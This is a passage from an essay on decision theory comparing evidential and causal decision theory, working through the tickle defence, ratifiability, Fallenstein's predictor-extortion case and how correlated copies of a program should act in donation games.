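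A better reasoner also loses the evidence sooner. Suppose Bob is faster than Alice, runs her program to the end before he chooses, and finds that she pays. His own choice is no longer evidence about hers, so under EDT he keeps his dollar and collects $3. Alice still can't predict either output, and if she overlooks his advantage, her d may be high enough for her to pay. If she realises that he will finish first and then keep his dollar whatever he finds, her d falls to zero and she keeps hers too. Cooperation fails here because Bob has computed more than Alice, even though both use the same decision rule and know the same facts about the world.

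### Deciding on a conclusion or on an act

"Logical EDT" describes an EDT agent that has beliefs about logical facts and whose conditional probabilities take those facts into account. It may not be a separate theory from EDT, because an agent that learns its conditional probabilities from past cases will also pick up evidence about logical facts unless its designer takes specific steps to prevent this.

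The tickle defence also has an answer to new versions of the smoking lesion that logical facts might produce. Suppose some mathematical fact makes a certain law of physics more likely, and this law leads both to more planets and to creatures that like gum. Chewing gum might then seem to be evidence about the number of planets. But the law affects the decision through evolution, which gives the creature its values and impulses, and a creature that already knows these learns nothing more about the law by chewing.

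An agent that doesn't always act on its reasoning is a harder case. Suppose that 20% of the time it ignores its conclusion and acts on impulse. Half of all such agents have a harmful gene, and on impulse those with the gene chew gum and those without it don't. If the agent's reasoning is equally likely to favor chewing or abstaining, independently of the gene, then 60% of the agents that chew have the gene, compared with 40% of those that abstain. Say that the gene lowers utility by 100 units and chewing gum raises it by 10. An agent that conditions on its act will then decide to abstain, even though it knows exactly how its impulses work.

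The agent gets better advice if it conditions on its conclusion. The gene is 50% likely whether the agent concludes that it should chew or that it shouldn't, so it may as well conclude that it should and enjoy the gum. This treats the conclusion as what the agent decides and the impulse as something that happens to it afterwards.

Between copies, the same change makes the evidence stronger. Suppose both players in the donation game are sure to reach the same conclusion, but each independently acts on a coin flip 20% of the time, and so follows the conclusion 90% of the time. While the agent thinks either conclusion equally likely:

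| The agent conditions on | Copy pays, given "pay" | Copy pays, given "don't pay" | Advantage of "pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| its act | 0.82 | 0.18 | $0.92 |
| its conclusion | 0.90 | 0.10 | $1.60 |

The advantage in the second row takes into account that the agent, too, sometimes fails to do what it concluded. If it conditions on its act, it has to allow for the chance that the act came from its own coin flip, in which case the act is no evidence about the copy. If it conditions on its conclusion instead, only the copy's coin flip weakens the evidence.

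The change makes sense because reasoning can settle only what the agent concludes, so the news an impulse would bring can't be a reason to conclude one thing rather than another. But EDT in its usual form ranks acts and has no rule about which events count as the agent's deciding. Such a rule looks rather like a causal judgement about what is up to the agent, and EDT was supposed to do without those. The change also has the same limit as Eells's first premise, because if the gene biases the reasoning itself, the conclusion is evidence of the gene too.

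### Paying to avoid bad news

In *Exploiting EDT* (2014), Benya Fallenstein granted that an artificial agent would know its own utility function and so would handle the smoking lesion correctly. Fallenstein wanted a case against EDT that would hold even for an agent with such self-knowledge, and proposed the following.

An EDT agent invests in the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal is about to break at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code, and is extremely good at predicting it, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent an e-mail asking for $100 million, but only in two cases:

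- (a) there is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay;
- (b) there is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that it won't.

The e-mail explains all this without revealing which case holds. If the agent pays, it should infer that it is in case (a) and has lost $100 million. If it refuses, it should infer that it is in case (b) and is about to lose $150 million. So it pays, though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

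An agent that would pay gets the e-mail whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is about $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse gets the e-mail only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million. Before any e-mail arrives, the agent's willingness to pay is no evidence about the scandal, because the researcher creates the correlation by choosing when to write.

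The trick works only if the researcher's predictions are extremely accurate. Scandals are so rare that even a few mistaken predictions would mean most refusals were not accompanied by a scandal. If the researcher is equally likely to err in either direction, the agent pays only if the error rate is below about 0.2%. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that had received the e-mail and refused would put the chance of a scandal at about 28%. Its expected loss would be roughly $43 million, so it would keep its money.

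In a comment on the post, Abram Demski tried out a tickle defence. If Fallenstein's argument works, the agent can follow it too, and can tell that it is the kind of agent that pays and that the researcher predicted this. When it considers refusing, it should still believe that the researcher expected payment, so refusing is no longer evidence of a scandal, and the agent refuses.

Demski meant this as a proof by contradiction, which is why it begins with an agent that knows it will pay and ends with the agent refusing. If the original argument were right, the agent would pay, and an agent that knew this would refuse, so the original argument must be wrong. However, Demski found the reply implausible. If the agent supposes that it refuses, it will probably also suppose that Fallenstein's argument fails for agents like itself, that the researcher knew this, and that the e-mail came because of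 a scandal.

The dispute is about what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines refusing. Demski's imagined defender holds the prediction fixed, as if the agent had reasoned its way to paying and then refused. An agent that is still reasoning has no such conclusion to hold fixed. If it refused, its reasoning would have led it to refuse, and a good predictor would have foreseen that.

Demski also gave a more technical reason why the agent would pay. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't been able to prove. Suppose it also follows a "chicken rule": if it can prove that it will take an act, it takes a different one. Otherwise it takes the act with the highest conditional expected utility.

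A proof that the agent will pay would make it refuse, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the agent's methods of proof are sound, it will never find such a proof and never trigger the rule. But the agent can't be sure of this. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that a consistent proof system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't rule out that it will trigger the rule, and can't predict with certainty that it will pay. It does know that the researcher will have predicted correctly, so Demski concluded that it pays and that the tickle defence fails.

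The chicken rule solves a problem for EDT, which can't compare acts once the agent is certain of one of them. The rule only prevents the agent from proving what it will do, and the agent may still be almost sure. Two exact copies that follow the rule can each be 99.9% sure of paying and still have a d of 1, so they pay and each gains $2.

The same uncertainty leads an EDT agent to pay both its copy and the researcher. Demski's imagined defender treats the agent's conclusion as already known. That would save the agent the $100 million, but it would also lead the agent to keep its dollar in the donation game. An agent that wants to pay its copy but not the researcher needs another reason to treat the two cases differently.

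## Knowing one's own conclusion or policy

An agent that has finished reasoning but not yet acted knows its own decision, which the deterministic twins didn't know while they were still working out their answer. Richard Jeffrey based a rule of choice on this moment. An option is ratifiable if the agent, supposing that it has decided on that option, finds it at least as good as the alternatives. Jeffrey's rule is to choose only ratifiable options. Sobel quotes a version that Jeffrey called romantic: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

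The test treats a decision and the act that carries it out as two events, since an agent can fail to do what it has decided. Suppose the players in the donation game are sure to reach the same decision, but each independently fails to carry it out 1% of the time. An agent that has decided to pay knows that its copy has also decided to pay, and will pay with probability 0.99. If the agent then fails to pay, it learns that it has failed to carry out its decision, which is no evidence about the copy.

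| Supposed decision | Value of paying | Value of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| pay | $1.97 | $2.97 |
| don't pay | -$0.97 | $0.03 |

Not paying is a dollar better in both rows, so only not paying is ratifiable. Jeffrey likewise found that only confessing is ratifiable in the prisoner's dilemma.

EDT without the test would recommend paying. An agent that thinks the two decisions equally likely has a d of about 0.96. Its act is excellent evidence of its decision, and its decision is conclusive evidence of the copy's decision. Once the agent takes its own decision as given, its act provides no further evidence about the copy.

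### Slips that strike both players

That calculation assumes that the players slip independently. Sobel describes a variant, which Jeffrey credited to Bas van Fraassen, in which whatever makes one prisoner slip tends to make the other slip too. Suppose that slips in the donation game always coincide. An agent that has decided to pay expects to gain $2 if it carries out the decision and nothing if it fails, because its copy will have failed too. Paying is now ratifiable, but not paying isn't, because an agent that decided to keep its dollar and then paid by mistake could expect its copy to have made the same mistake, which would leave each of them $2 better off.

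Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and this case turned him against ratifiability as a general solution. Sobel considered the case possible but far-fetched. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, so a slip would have to be something like a stroke or a dose of truth serum, and it is hard to see why that would happen to both prisoners or to neither. He preferred his popcorn problem as an objection, because going for popcorn is ratifiable there and staying seated isn't.

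Sobel is probably right about human prisoners, but copies of a program can easily make the same slips. If both take their "random" numbers from the same generator with the same starting value, they will depart from their decisions on exactly the same occasions.

The tickle defence needs a similar assumption, which *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) calls "symmetric fallibility". Roughly, whatever the other player does, the agent must think itself as likely to slip into an act as out of it. Eells and Elliott Sober defended the assumption by arguing that an agent has no use for a theory of rational choice if it believes something will push its act into line with the correlation whatever it decides. They thought it less appropriate to apply such a theory the more the agent's slips depart from symmetry. Armendt replies that correlated slips needn't make any act inevitable.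 That seems right for the players above, since their decisions settle what they do 99% of the time.

### When a ratifiable act is also CDT's choice

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition of ratifiability that doesn't depend on slips. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

```
U(A | A)  ≥  U(B | A)

U(B | A)  =  sum over states K of   P(K | A) × value of B in K
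```

To find U(B | A), the agent takes the beliefs it would have on learning that it does A, and works out what B would cause if the world were that way. U(A | A) is EDT's value for A. In the donation game, if p is the probability that the copy pays given that the agent pays, then paying scores 3p - 1 and not paying scores 3p. Paying therefore fails at every value of p, even against an exact copy. However, applying the definition requires knowing which states the agent's acts can't influence, and Skyrms acknowledges that this takes causal judgement.

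Skyrms proves that a ratifiable act is the one CDT recommends if three conditions hold. The agent must end deliberation certain of the act, the act must have remained ratifiable over some final stretch of deliberation, and the probabilities of states given acts must have changed continuously. When the agent is certain of an act, conditioning on it leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. If another act then had a higher causal expected utility, it would also have looked better just beforehand, and the chosen act wouldn't have been ratifiable.

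This doesn't make EDT and CDT agree about every option, and Skyrms also proves that no coherent model of deliberation can guarantee that they do. In his counterexample, a "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, the agent gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon is right, so EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. If the agent settles on the first act, CDT values that act at 1 and the second at 0, because the demon has predicted the first.

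Further thought can't make these values converge. The agent gives zero probability to a mismatch between its act and the prediction. If it later raised that probability, someone could profit by taking a bet on a mismatch from the agent for free beforehand and selling it back afterwards.

An agent facing an exact copy likewise assigns probability zero to two outcomes, those in which only one player pays. By Skyrms's reasoning, d must then stay at 1 until the agent is certain of its act, at which point d is undefined. The gradual narrowing in Huttegger's model would require the agent to raise a probability it had set at zero. If there is any chance of a malfunction, the two probabilities are no longer zero and this proof does not apply.

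Jeffrey considered both kinds of case in a later chapter, *Decision*. He imagined the agent and the predictor each drawing a ticket from the same urn, which contains two kinds of ticket in an unknown proportion. If the players in the donation game draw tickets marked "pay" or "keep", and every proportion is equally likely, d is exactly 1/3, the value at which EDT is indifferent. As the agent becomes surer that it will pay, d falls, reaching only 0.001 when the agent is 99.9% sure.

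But if the urn is known to contain only one kind of ticket, the link is perfect and lasts until the moment of decision. Jeffrey found this "very hard to swallow as a real possibility", but it is a reasonably accurate description of two copies of a deterministic program with identical inputs.

Skyrms also considers an agent that knows it will choose whatever has the highest causal expected utility when it finishes deliberating, and knows how it would break ties. He shows that this agent must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, it gives zero probability to taking one box from the start, so EDT has nothing to compare. In the donation game, it would be certain of keeping its dollar. The result is limited because it assumes the agent knows it follows CDT, and an agent that knew it followed EDT could not draw the same conclusion.

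Some defenders of CDT have also doubted whether choices need to be ratifiable. Schwarz recalls that adding the requirement to CDT was popular in the early 1980s. Armendt discusses a case from Eells and William Harper in which a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C:

| | C forecast | C not forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable, because B looks better if the agent supposes it has chosen A, and A looks better if it supposes it has chosen C. Yet according to CDT, an agent that is 60% confident the predictor forecast C should choose A. Eells and Harper count this against CDT, while Armendt thinks A is the correct choice for an agent with those beliefs.

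### An agent that knows its policy exactly

A stronger version of the tickle defence keeps EDT's own rule and changes only what the agent knows. It goes as follows:

1. The agent selects a policy, but with a small probability ε it does something else. Both acts therefore have a probability above zero, and EDT can compare them.
2. The agent knows which policy it selects. All it doesn't know is whether this is one of the occasions when it departs from the policy.
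3. It conditions on each act in the usual way and picks the better one.

Let ε be 0.01 and suppose the known policy is to pay. The copy runs the same program, so the agent also knows the copy's policy. If the agent considers not paying, it must suppose it is departing from its policy. Whether the copy would depart too depends on the random bits that trigger departures.

| Copy's random bits | Copy pays, given that the agent pays | Copy pays, given that it doesn't | d | Value of paying | Value of not paying |
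|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | $1.97 | $2.97 |
| shared | 1 | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $0.00 |

EDT recommends keeping the dollar if the bits are independent and paying if they are shared. If an agent is unsure which is true, its d equals the probability that the bits are shared, so it should pay in the donation game if that probability is above one third.

The departures by themselves do little to weaken the evidence. Without knowledge of its policy, the agent would have a d of about 0.96, as it did before it supposed its decision. Being nearly sure of the policy is not enough either. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its policy is to pay. If it finds itself not paying, it should consider it about equally likely that it was wrong about the policy and that it departed from it, and d is still 0.49. With independent bits, it has to be about 99.5% sure before keeping the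 dollar becomes the better choice. In general, its doubt about its policy must be less than about half of ε, so the rarer its departures are, the surer it has to be of its policy.

With independent bits, an EDT agent can't know that its policy is to pay, because knowing this would lead it to choose not to pay, making the supposed knowledge false. The only policy it can both know and follow is not paying. Against a copy that pays 1% of the time whatever the agent does, paying is worth -$0.97 and not paying is worth $0.03, so the agent has no reason to switch to paying. With shared bits, paying is the only policy it can both know and follow.

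In the independent case, each player gains about 2 cents on average. Each would have gained $1.98 if both had followed a policy of paying, so exact self-knowledge can cost a pair of EDT agents most of what they could have gained.

In some games, no policy of choosing one particular act is stable. In Skyrms's "mean demon" problem, an agent chooses between two acts. It loses 50 if it chooses the first and the demon has foreseen this, 100 if it chooses the second and the demon has foreseen this, and nothing otherwise. Whichever act the agent expects to choose, the other looks better. The two look equally good only if the agent is two-thirds sure of choosing the first. Such an agent can't predict its act, though it may know the probability of each.

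### Treating a correlated event as an effect

Once an agent knows its policy, its act can be evidence only about things that vary with its random departures from that policy. This idea underlies a proposed rule called the Law of Logical Causality. Under the rule, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act.

A perfect predictor foresees the departures too. Under the law, an agent in Newcomb's problem must therefore treat the contents of the opaque box as an effect of its choice, so CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does. In Death in Damascus with a perfect predictor, the agent must treat Death's location as depending on its own, so a CDT agent no longer has a reason to switch cities. An ordinary lesion is still treated as a cause of smoking, because someone who knows their decision exactly wouldn't revise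 the probability that they'll smoke if they learned they had the lesion.

For copies, the right choice under the law depends on whether they share their random bits. If the bits are independent, learning the copy's act wouldn't change the agent's expectation about its own act, so it should keep the dollar under both CDT and EDT. If the bits are shared, the agent must treat the copy's act as an effect of its own, so it should pay under both theories.

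Jeffrey's chapter gives the law some unexpected support. He proposed that someone treats one event as promoting another if, as the probability of the first changes, the probability of the second stays the same both given that the first happens and given that it doesn't. The probability that an exact copy pays is 1 given that the agent pays and 0 given that it doesn't, however confident the agent is of paying. By Jeffrey's test, the agent treats its own payment as promoting the copy's.

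But the copy must also apply the law, and so treat the agent's payment as an effect of its own. They can't both be right about what physically causes what. The law is easier to accept as a constraint on the model an agent uses to choose than as a claim about the world. It also has an awkward consequence in the case of a lesion that makes the hand slip after the decision. News of such a lesion would change the probability of smoking, so the agent would have to treat the lesion as an effect and might abstain from smoking to avoid it.

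The Troll Bridge problem raises a harder difficulty. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the arithmetic the agent reasons with is inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, in which case crossing is safe. But anything can be proved in an inconsistent system, so an agent that relies on proofs would probably behave differently if its arithmetic were inconsistent. The law then requires the agent to treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its choice, so it may refuse to cross a safe bridge for fear of making arithmetic inconsistent.

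The law may not be justified in Troll Bridge, since its purpose is to make CDT and EDT agree when an agent's choice is ratifiable. But the law as stated gives no way to tell which cases it is justified in.

### Deliberating about a choice one can predict

The strong tickle defence assumes that an agent can know which policy it will select while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn reject this sort of assumption. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi defends the weaker claim that an agent choosing among several options must regard each of them as a serious possibility, and the stronger claim that the agent shouldn't assign any probability to choosing a given option.

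Levi argues from bets. Suppose the agent prefers to keep its dollar, and someone offers it a ticket that pays 10 cents if it keeps the dollar. The agent can make sure the ticket wins, so it should be willing to pay any price up to 10 cents for it. If its fair betting rate is its probability, it must be certain that it will keep the dollar. Paying the dollar is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weaker claim it isn't an option, and there is nothing left for a rule of choice to rule out.

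In Spohn's version, an agent's interest in such a bet depends only on how much it stands to gain. If the agent thinks paying is 50 cents worse than not paying, it will pay for a net gain of 60 cents but not for one of 40 cents, whatever the odds. He also argued that probabilities for acts play no role in deciding, since an agent chooses the act it likes best however probable that act is. Levi agrees with him about this. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation, but not incoherent in themselves.

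In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz disputes these arguments. Levi quotes him as objecting that an agent that pays the full 10 cents can at best break even, so it should refuse if it has any doubt about what it will do. Levi answers that accepting the bet and keeping the dollar is, by hypothesis, a single option, which the agent is sure to carry out if it chooses it. Levi can't give that answer for an agent that departs from its policy 1% of the time.

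In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects equating probabilities with betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. He also points out that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, because the purpose of deliberation is to find that out.

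There is still something odd about predicting a choice that is yours to make. *Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 draft, distinguishes asking whether you will lose from asking whether to lose, and holds that only you can ask the second about yourself. Liu and Price defend the ban on similar grounds, as a case of what philosophers call transparency. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about their own mind. Similarly, an agent that wants to know whether it will pay has to consider whether to pay.

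Suppose Levi and Spohn are right that the agent has no probability for its own act. Hájek observes that an agent certain that its twin will choose as it does can't then have a probability for the twin's act either, which he considers a drawback of the view. But the agent's act can still be evidence about the copy's. EDT needs only the probability that the copy pays *given* each of the agent's acts, and an agent could have those conditional probabilities without having a probability for the acts themselves. For an exact copy they are 1 and 0, so d is 1 and the agent pays. The strong tickle defence can't be used, however, because it requires the agent to expect to follow a known policy 99% of the time.

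Probability textbooks define the probability of S given A as P(S and A) divided by P(A), which makes no sense if the ban is right and P(A) doesn't exist. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, and a defender of the ban who wants to use EDT would have to do the same. CDT has a related problem whenever its verdict depends on how likely the copy is to pay. Its verdict in the donation game doesn't depend on this.

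If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, an agent may assign probabilities to its own acts, and the strong tickle defence can at least begin. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the agent knows its policy and whether the players depart from it independently. Hájek reports a compromise suggested by Huw Price, in which a deliberating agent may have such probabilities, but they are "muted" and don't guide its decision. It is hard to see how this would work with an exact copy, because the agent's probability that it will pay is also its probability that the copy will pay. The agent would have to ignore that probability for its own act while using it for the copy's.

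Hájek follows James Joyce in saying that an agent's own volition screens off the evidence that onlookers use to predict its choice. An agent can also make a belief about its decision true by acting on it. On this view, such beliefs help to cause the act but don't justify it, so they give a CDT agent no reason to pay its copy. It is also a poor idea for an EDT agent to hold its known policy fixed while it is still choosing, because if it leaned the other way, its belief about its policy would change, and so would its copy's.

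Treating conditional probabilities as basic also lets an agent compare its options once it is certain which one it will choose. Suppose an agent with an exact twin is certain that it will pay. When it considers not paying, d is 1 if it imagines that their shared reasoning reached a different conclusion, and 0 if it imagines that it alone failed to act on that reasoning. The dispute over Fallenstein's e-mail also depended on which of these the agent imagines.

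## Copies that have received different observations

Deterministic copies in identical rooms must make the same choice. If one copy sees a red light and the other sees a blue one, they might not, because the program could pay on red and keep its dollar on blue. How much evidence one copy's choice still gives about the other's depends on how the difference matters. It may never enter the players' reasoning, it may enter their reasoning or give them different roles in the game, or it may show one player what the other has chosen.

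Oesterheld imagines players who get the same letter, one in Times New Roman and another in Arial. The players themselves might also differ slightly. One might have forgotten a childhood memory, or another might be better at basketball. Oesterheld thinks such players are very likely, though not certain, to choose alike, and he expects the correlation to stay strong as long as the differences don't affect anyone's reasoning.

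Let m be the probability that the copy's choice differs from the agent's, and suppose m is the same whichever act the agent considers. Then d = 1 - 2m. If the font has a 2% chance of causing a mismatch, d is 0.96. The agent should pay in the donation game unless m is greater than 1/3, so in this case it should pay.

Small differences can add up, though. If each of k differences independently has a probability m of reversing the copy's answer, d is (1 - 2m)^k. This stays above a third for up to 26 differences when m is 2%, but for only up to four when m is 10%.

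### Which of the copy's acts corresponds to the agent's

When two players are in different situations, it may be unclear what counts as doing the same thing. Oesterheld describes Anna, who hurts her right arm and bandages it. Later, Bob hurts his left arm. We expect Bob to bandage his left arm because we understand why Anna bandaged her right, even though "bandage the right arm" is a correct description of what she did.

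The same ambiguity affects d. Finnveden's full notation includes an act for each player, and he shortens it only when each of one player's acts clearly corresponds to one of the other's and every such pair gives the same value. Suppose two otherwise exact copies play the donation game, but the button that pays is on the left in one room and on the right in the other. If the layout doesn't influence their reasoning, an agent that presses its left button can be sure that its copy presses its right button. So d is -1 for "the copy presses its left button" and 1 for "the copy pays". Both values are correct, but only the second helps the agent predict whether it will get its $3.

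EDT doesn't strictly need a list of corresponding acts, since it uses only the probability that the copy pays given each of the agent's own acts. But to estimate those probabilities when the copy is in a different situation, the agent has to consider what the reasoning that leads it to pay would lead the copy to do.

Oesterheld compares this to a problem in Kant's ethics. Kant asked people to act only on a maxim, or principle, that they could want everyone to follow, but nobody has a precise method for working out which maxim an act expresses. Oesterheld is more hopeful about correlated decisions. He thinks a complete theory of how an agent should decide and form beliefs about a world that includes itself would also settle which decisions are correlated, though the answer would probably depend on the agent's priors.

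### Red and blue

A small example shows how much the priors matter. An agent in the donation game sees a red light, and it knows that its copy sees a blue one. Both run the same program, which takes the colour as an input, so there are four policies the program might follow. The agent hasn't yet worked out which one it is, and gives them these weights:

| Policy | Weight | Agent, on red | Copy, on blue |
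|---|---|---|---|
| pay on both colours | 0.4 | pays | pays |
| pay on neither | 0.4 | keeps | keeps |
| pay on red only | 0.1 | pays | keeps |
| pay on blue only | 0.1 | keeps | pays |

If the agent pays, only "both colours" and "red only" remain possible. The copy pays only under "both colours", so the probability that the copy pays is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the agent keeps its dollar, the copy pays only under "blue only", which then has a probability of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. So d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and under EDT the agent pays and expects to be 80 cents better off by doing so.

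With a weight of 0.25 on each policy, both probabilities are 0.5 and d is zero, so the agent keeps its dollar. The lights, the program and the payoffs are the same as before, but the agent now assigns a different probability to its program treating the two colours alike. In this symmetrical set-up, paying is better only if that probability exceeds two thirds.

These weights express logical uncertainty, and the agent can revise them by deliberating. If it has considered the payoffs and the copy at length without ever using the colour as a premise, it should move weight towards the policies that ignore colour.

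Things are different if the lights affect the payoffs. Suppose paying costs $1 for a player who sees red but $2.50 for one who sees blue, and both players know this. If the copy sees blue and starts from a d of 0.6, it expects paying to leave it 70 cents worse off, so it keeps its money. An agent that sees red and can follow this calculation knows the copy won't pay, whatever the agent does, so the agent's d falls to zero and it keeps its dollar too. The difference in role ends the cooperation, even though the players reason in exactly the same way.

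Like Dennis's rule, which exempted only him, the policy "pay on blue only" doesn't help an agent that sees red, because a program that exempts whichever colour it sees will always keep its dollar. Under FDT, the corresponding problem is whether a program given two different inputs still counts as one computation.

The correlation between the copies' choices can also be negative. If "red only" and "blue only" have weights of 0.4 each and the other two policies 0.1 each, d is -0.6, and paying is evidence that the copy will keep its dollar. Oesterheld doubts that negative correlations are common. An agent would have to reason much as the others do and then reverse the conclusion, and evolution seems unlikely to produce many minds like that.

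He also shows a limit to how negative the correlations in a group can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. In a group of n agents, the average covariance between two members can't be lower than -1/(4(n - 1)). If each agent is 50% likely to cooperate, the average d can't be lower than -1/(n - 1). This lower limit is -1 for two agents but about -0.05 for 20. The upper limit is 1 for a group of any size.

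Suppose the 20 players in Oesterheld's game, where cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting gives the defector $5, all run the program that probably distinguishes between colours. Ten see red and ten see blue. For a player on red, d is 1 for each of the nine others on red and -0.6 for each of the ten on blue. Cooperating therefore raises the expected number of other cooperators by three, which is worth $6 to the player, compared with the $5 from defecting.

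### Hearing what the others have chosen

Oesterheld sets another version of this game in a town where the players answer by postcard. One player writes a "C", for cooperate, and takes the card to the post office. The postal worker reads it and explains that the staff have bet on these replies for years and can now predict them almost perfectly. More recently, the staff began telling every player what the others will do, and adjusted their methods until their predictions were practically flawless again. The worker tells the player, with high confidence, that 18 of the 19 others will defect, and hands back the card with a pen.

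Cooperating is worthwhile under EDT only if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. Once the player has heard a nearly flawless prediction, the expected number is about one whether the player cooperates or defects. So the player should change the "C" to a "D" and collect $7 instead of $2.

All the other players get similar news and draw the same conclusion, which is presumably why so many of them defect. If nobody had heard anything and all had cooperated, each would have received $38. Good news wouldn't have helped either, because a player who hears that all the others are cooperating also does better by defecting. The staff therefore can't tell everyone this and still be right.

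The prediction has to be very reliable to have this effect. Suppose an agent plays the donation game against a near copy that makes the same choice as the agent with probability 0.95, so that d is 0.9. Someone tells the agent that the copy is keeping its dollar, and the chance that this report is right depends only on what the copy does.

| Accuracy of the report | Copy pays, given that the agent pays | Copy pays, given that it doesn't | d |
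|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

An agent that hears from a 90% accurate source that its copy is keeping the dollar should still pay. If it pays, its resemblance to the copy is stronger evidence of the copy's choice than the report is, so it should conclude that the source was probably wrong. Keeping the dollar is the better choice only if the source's accuracy is above about 97.4%. If d starts at 1, no fallible report can lower it.

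### Evidence that leaves d the same on average

Learning the copy's colour can also lower d, but its effect differs from that of the postal worker's news. Suppose the agent on red doesn't know which colour its copy sees and thinks red and blue equally likely. It gives the four policies their original weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If the copy also sees red, the players have the same input and d is 1. If the copy sees blue, d is 0.6. Before finding out, the agent expects its copy to pay with probability 0.9 if it pays itself and 0.1 if it doesn't, so d is 0.8, halfway between the two values it might have afterwards.

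Finnveden proves that this holds generally for evidence that is independent of the agent's act. Let T and F be the two things the agent might learn. The probability that the copy pays, given each of the agent's acts, is an average over T and F:

```
d =   P(T | agent pays)  × P(copy pays | agent pays, T)
    + P(F | agent pays)  × P(copy pays | agent pays, F)
    - P(T | agent keeps) × P(copy pays | agent keeps, T)
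    - P(F | agent keeps) × P(copy pays | agent keeps, F)
```

Now suppose that T is equally likely whether the agent pays or keeps its dollar. The same is then true of F, and the four terms can be grouped in pairs:

```
d = P(T) × d(T) + P(F) × d(F)
```

Here d(T) and d(F) are the values of d after the agent learns T or F. The right-hand side is the value of d the agent should expect after looking. Looking may raise or lower d, but the agent can't predict which.

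Finnveden derives the independence he needs from an assumption he calls "no prediction". Under this assumption, nothing a player observes, apart from its own choice and the effects of that choice, is more likely given one of the other player's acts than given another. This excludes cases in which one player cooperates because it foresees that the other will. Finnveden also assumes that the players' decisions are correlated only because they think they may be running similar algorithms.

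The agent's decision can change even if the average stays the same. With equal weights on the four policies, d is 0.5 while the copy's colour is unknown, so the agent pays. If it then learns that the copy sees blue, d drops to zero and the agent keeps its dollar.

The postal worker's report fails the test because the agent's act is evidence about what the report will be. With a source that is 99% accurate, the probability of the report "your copy is paying" is about 0.94 if the agent pays and about 0.06 if it keeps its dollar, so the terms in the long sum can't be grouped in pairs. Whichever report arrives, d falls from 0.9 to 0.16, so the agent knows beforehand that listening will remove most of the evidence its act gives about its copy's choice. If the source is flawless, the agent's act is excellent evidence about the report until it arrives, after which the act is no longer evidence of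 anything.

Finnveden gives an even simpler example of evidence to avoid when calculating a player's influence over Alice, which is Alice's actual choice. Given that she paid, the probability that she pays is 1 whatever the other player does, and given that she didn't, it is 0, so the calculated influence is zero in both cases.

Self-knowledge can fail the test in the same way. An agent with a 90% inclination to pay is much more likely to pay than one with a 10% inclination, so its inclination isn't independent of its act. The smoker's desire isn't independent of smoking either. This is why an agent can expect to lose evidence by learning its own motives, but not by learning the colour of its copy's light.

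### A circle of three players

An observation can also make the dependence between two players one-sided. Finnveden puts Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the player on their right. Alice can send money to Carol, Carol to Bob, and Bob to Alice. Before choosing, each of them learns whether the player on their right has paid. Somebody has to go first, so a coin flip decides what one randomly selected player is told.

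Alice has therefore usually seen what Carol did, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about it. She has not seen Bob's choice, and only Bob can send her money.

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the three share an inclination to pay of either 90% or 10%, each equally likely, and that what they see doesn't change it. Suppose also that the circle is much larger than three, so Alice can ignore the chance that her report came from the coin. Before she sees anything, d is 0.64 for each neighbour. After she sees Carol's choice, d is zero for Carol and 0.39 for Bob, whether Carol paid or not. The value for Bob falls because Alice has already learned a good deal from Carol's choice about the inclination they all share. Paying costs a tenth of what it sends, so Alice needs a d of only 0.1, and she pays Carol. Bob has seen Alice's choice, so his d for her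 is zero.

Finnveden notes that the circle is an exception to his "no prediction" assumption. Bob usually sees what Alice did before he chooses, so she might also influence him causally unless his inclination is fixed, as it is in these figures.

He then gives each player two buttons, one for each of the other players. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends $3 to that player. He stipulates that d is 0.5 for Alice's choice as evidence about Bob's, for Bob's about Carol's and for Carol's about Alice's, and zero in the other direction. Alice does better to pay Carol than Bob, even though her choice is evidence only about Bob's. If she pays Carol, the corresponding act for Bob is to pay Alice, so she gains 50 cents on average. If she pays Bob, the corresponding act for him is to pay Carol, so Alice loses a dollar.

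Alice's best choice is thus to pay the player whose choice is evidence about hers, but she sees this only if she matches acts by the players' positions in the circle. If she matched them by name, so that her paying Carol corresponded to Bob's paying Carol, neither button would seem worth pressing.

### Conditioning on a fact and being the agent that has seen it

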